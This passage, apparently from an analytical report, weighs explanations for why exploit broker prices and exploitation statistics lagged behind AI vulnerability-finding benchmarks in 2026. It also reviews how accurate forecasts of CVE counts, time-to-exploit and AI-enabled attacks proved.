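The scores should not be summed, because a good result on one test can't make up for failure on another. For example, the rediscovery rate has a clear expected direction, but that is of little use while nobody publishes the rate.

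The measures with the best scores track models or defenders. They can indicate that an attack has become possible, but they are little help in predicting whether anyone will carry it out.

### Why might the market stay still while benchmarks jump?

When TrendAI checked in April, Crowdfense's offers for phone exploits had not changed since 2024. The delay before CISA lists new vulnerabilities as exploited also showed no change for bugs disclosed up to mid-July. Lbath and colleagues give two possible explanations for the exploitation data: defenders may have handled more findings at the same pace, or attackers may not yet use AI at scale or in ways that the catalogues record. A third possibility is that access to the best models was restricted, which could also explain why attackers weren't using them.

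If restricted access kept good enough models from attackers, the measures should move soon after comparable open-weight models appear. Browser engines should be among the first targets, because GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on exploits for them. Brokers might then change their offers for browser exploits before their offers for full phone chains. The number of vulnerabilities attacked within days of disclosure should also rise for those disclosed after August, which would show up in figures published in early 2027.

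The autumn rise in attacks fits this timing, but restricted access is unlikely to be the full explanation. Commercial agents such as Aikido Attack were already finding real bugs reliably before August. Attackers may have lacked the best exploit-writing models but still had useful bug finders.

Attackers with access to good models may still adopt them slowly because their existing methods work. They also have to build software around a model and learn which of its findings are usable. If so, attacks should increase gradually over several quarters rather than jump when a new model comes out.

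Exploitation of n-days should increase first because a patch guides attackers to the bug, as *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) notes. In Google's count, exploited n-days rose much faster than zero-days, which fits this prediction. Broker offers might not move for a long time, because attackers who can easily exploit n-days have no new reason to buy zero-days.

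Vendors had early access to Mythos Preview and already had their own source code, so they may have fixed bugs before attackers could find them. Vendors' own CVE records grew much faster than third parties', which supports this explanation. If vendors keep fixing bugs first, attackers will probably find fewer zero-days in well-searched products, and brokers will probably raise their offers for the ones that remain.

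Zero-day attacks could increase first, though. IT Brief UK (2026) argues that an attacker who expects someone else to find a bug has less reason to save it and will use it sooner. Google's count of 22 zero-days in August could be an early sign of this, but a single month is weak evidence. Any such increase should end once attackers have used up the bugs they had saved.

Defenders' success has been uneven. Most bugs that outsiders report in bulk remain unfixed, so attackers may move to smaller projects that have not fixed known bugs.

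All three explanations could be partly true. To tell them apart, researchers could compare attacks on products whose vendors had Mythos Preview early with attacks on similar products whose vendors did not. If restricted access was the main barrier, attacks on both groups should rise after August. If defenders gained a lasting advantage, the rise should be much larger in the second group. If adoption is slow, attacks on both should rise gradually, with no clear break in August. The products in both groups would need to be similarly popular and patched by customers at similar speeds, because either factor could change how often criminals attack them.

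### Who already forecasts with these measures?

FIRST forecasts the number of CVE records each year, mainly to help security teams plan. For 2025 it predicted 41,000 to 50,000, according to BetaNews' *Record-breaking number of vulnerabilities predicted for 2025* (2025). Trend Micro's *Making Sense of the Vulnpocalypse* (2026) puts the actual total at 48,185, which is within that range.

The 2026 forecast was much less accurate. In June FIRST raised its estimate to about 66,000 CVEs, and Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) attributed the growth mostly to AI tools. A month earlier, Gamblin had attributed the growth almost entirely to changes in cataloguing. He had also revised his own projection to 65,632.

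Both revisions were far too low. The count passed 66,000 in September (DefectDojo, *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning*, 2026) and had passed 100,000 by 18 November (Abdullahi, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026). FIRST's original 90% interval ran from 30,012 to 117,673. If records continue at October's daily rate, the year will end at around 123,000, just above that interval.

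Even a good forecast of CVE records would be of little use for predicting attacks. Gamblin classed a record as "actionable" if it was in the KEV catalogue or had at least a 10% estimated chance of exploitation. He projected that fewer than 1% of new records from GitHub and VulnCheck, the two issuers behind most of the early growth, would be actionable.

The Zero Day Clock, a website created by Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig, forecasts time-to-exploit. It fits an exponential curve to each year's median:

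Time-to-exploit = *a* × e^(−*b* × (year − 2018))

Here *a* is the starting value and *b* is the rate of decline. Tom's Hardware's *Zero-Day Clock visualizes and quantifies the effects of AI on software security* (2026) reports a prediction that the time will fall to one hour in 2027.

That prediction is very sensitive to the data. Resilient Cyber's *The Zero Day Clock Is Ticking* gives medians of 771 days for 2018 and 84 days for 2021. An exponential curve through those two points reaches one hour in about 2031, so the 2027 date depends on a steeper fall after 2021. An exponential curve also never reaches zero, but the Clock's mean was already negative by 23 July 2026, according to IT Brief UK.

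*Zero Day Clock* (Jericho, 2026) raises more basic objections to the site of the same name. Jericho, who works on a commercial vulnerability database, found that the site used two definitions of the interval it measures, one ending with an attack and the other with the availability of an exploit. Few organisations recorded attacks systematically in 2018, which makes the early years hard to compare with later ones. The Clock also counted 320 zero-days for 2024, compared with 89 in Jericho's database. Jericho attributes part of the gap to the Clock's use of CVE dates as disclosure dates.

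The investment firm a16z predicted an even shorter time of one minute during 2027. Strike's *1 minute* reports that others disputed that figure and that the Clock later revised its method. It is too early to score the 2027 predictions, and changes in method would make them difficult to score.

In January 2026, the security firm CYFIRMA predicted that 40–55% of breaches would begin with the exploitation of known vulnerabilities. In July, CYFIRMA's *Crystal Ball Series* (2026) marked the prediction as validated, although the figure it cited as evidence, 31% of breaches, was below the predicted range and included exploitation of zero-days as well as known vulnerabilities.

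Public forecasting questions have clearer rules. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) asked whether such an attack would disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before 1 July 2026. The final forecast from 67 participants was 4%, and the event did not happen. The rules counted AI-written phishing messages as substantial use of AI, so the negative result isn't limited to fully automated attacks. But the rules excluded pure espionage, and the question closed before GLM-5.3 came out. We also can't tell from one outcome whether 4% was a better estimate than 10%.

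Metaculus also hosted a question on one of these measures, the number of new KEV listings in July 2026 (*How many known vulnerabilities will the U.S. Cybersecurity & Infrastructure Security Agency*). Its 131 forecasters gave 18–22 additions the highest probability, at 31%, and gave 28 or more a 22% chance. Metaculus lists the question as closed and awaiting resolution.

Those forecasters expected a fairly normal month. The catalogue grew by about 20% in 2025, according to heise's *CISA catalog of attacked vulnerabilities grew by 20 percent in 2025*, which implies roughly 20 additions a month. Jericho counted 1,536 entries on 11 March 2026, and Gamblin's data include 1,587 up to 1 May, so the spring rate was closer to 30 a month. That increase may not be lasting, because CISA adds some old cases in batches and the counts are only seven weeks apart. Asking a similar question every month would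 show whether forecasters notice a lasting increase before it appears in yearly reports.
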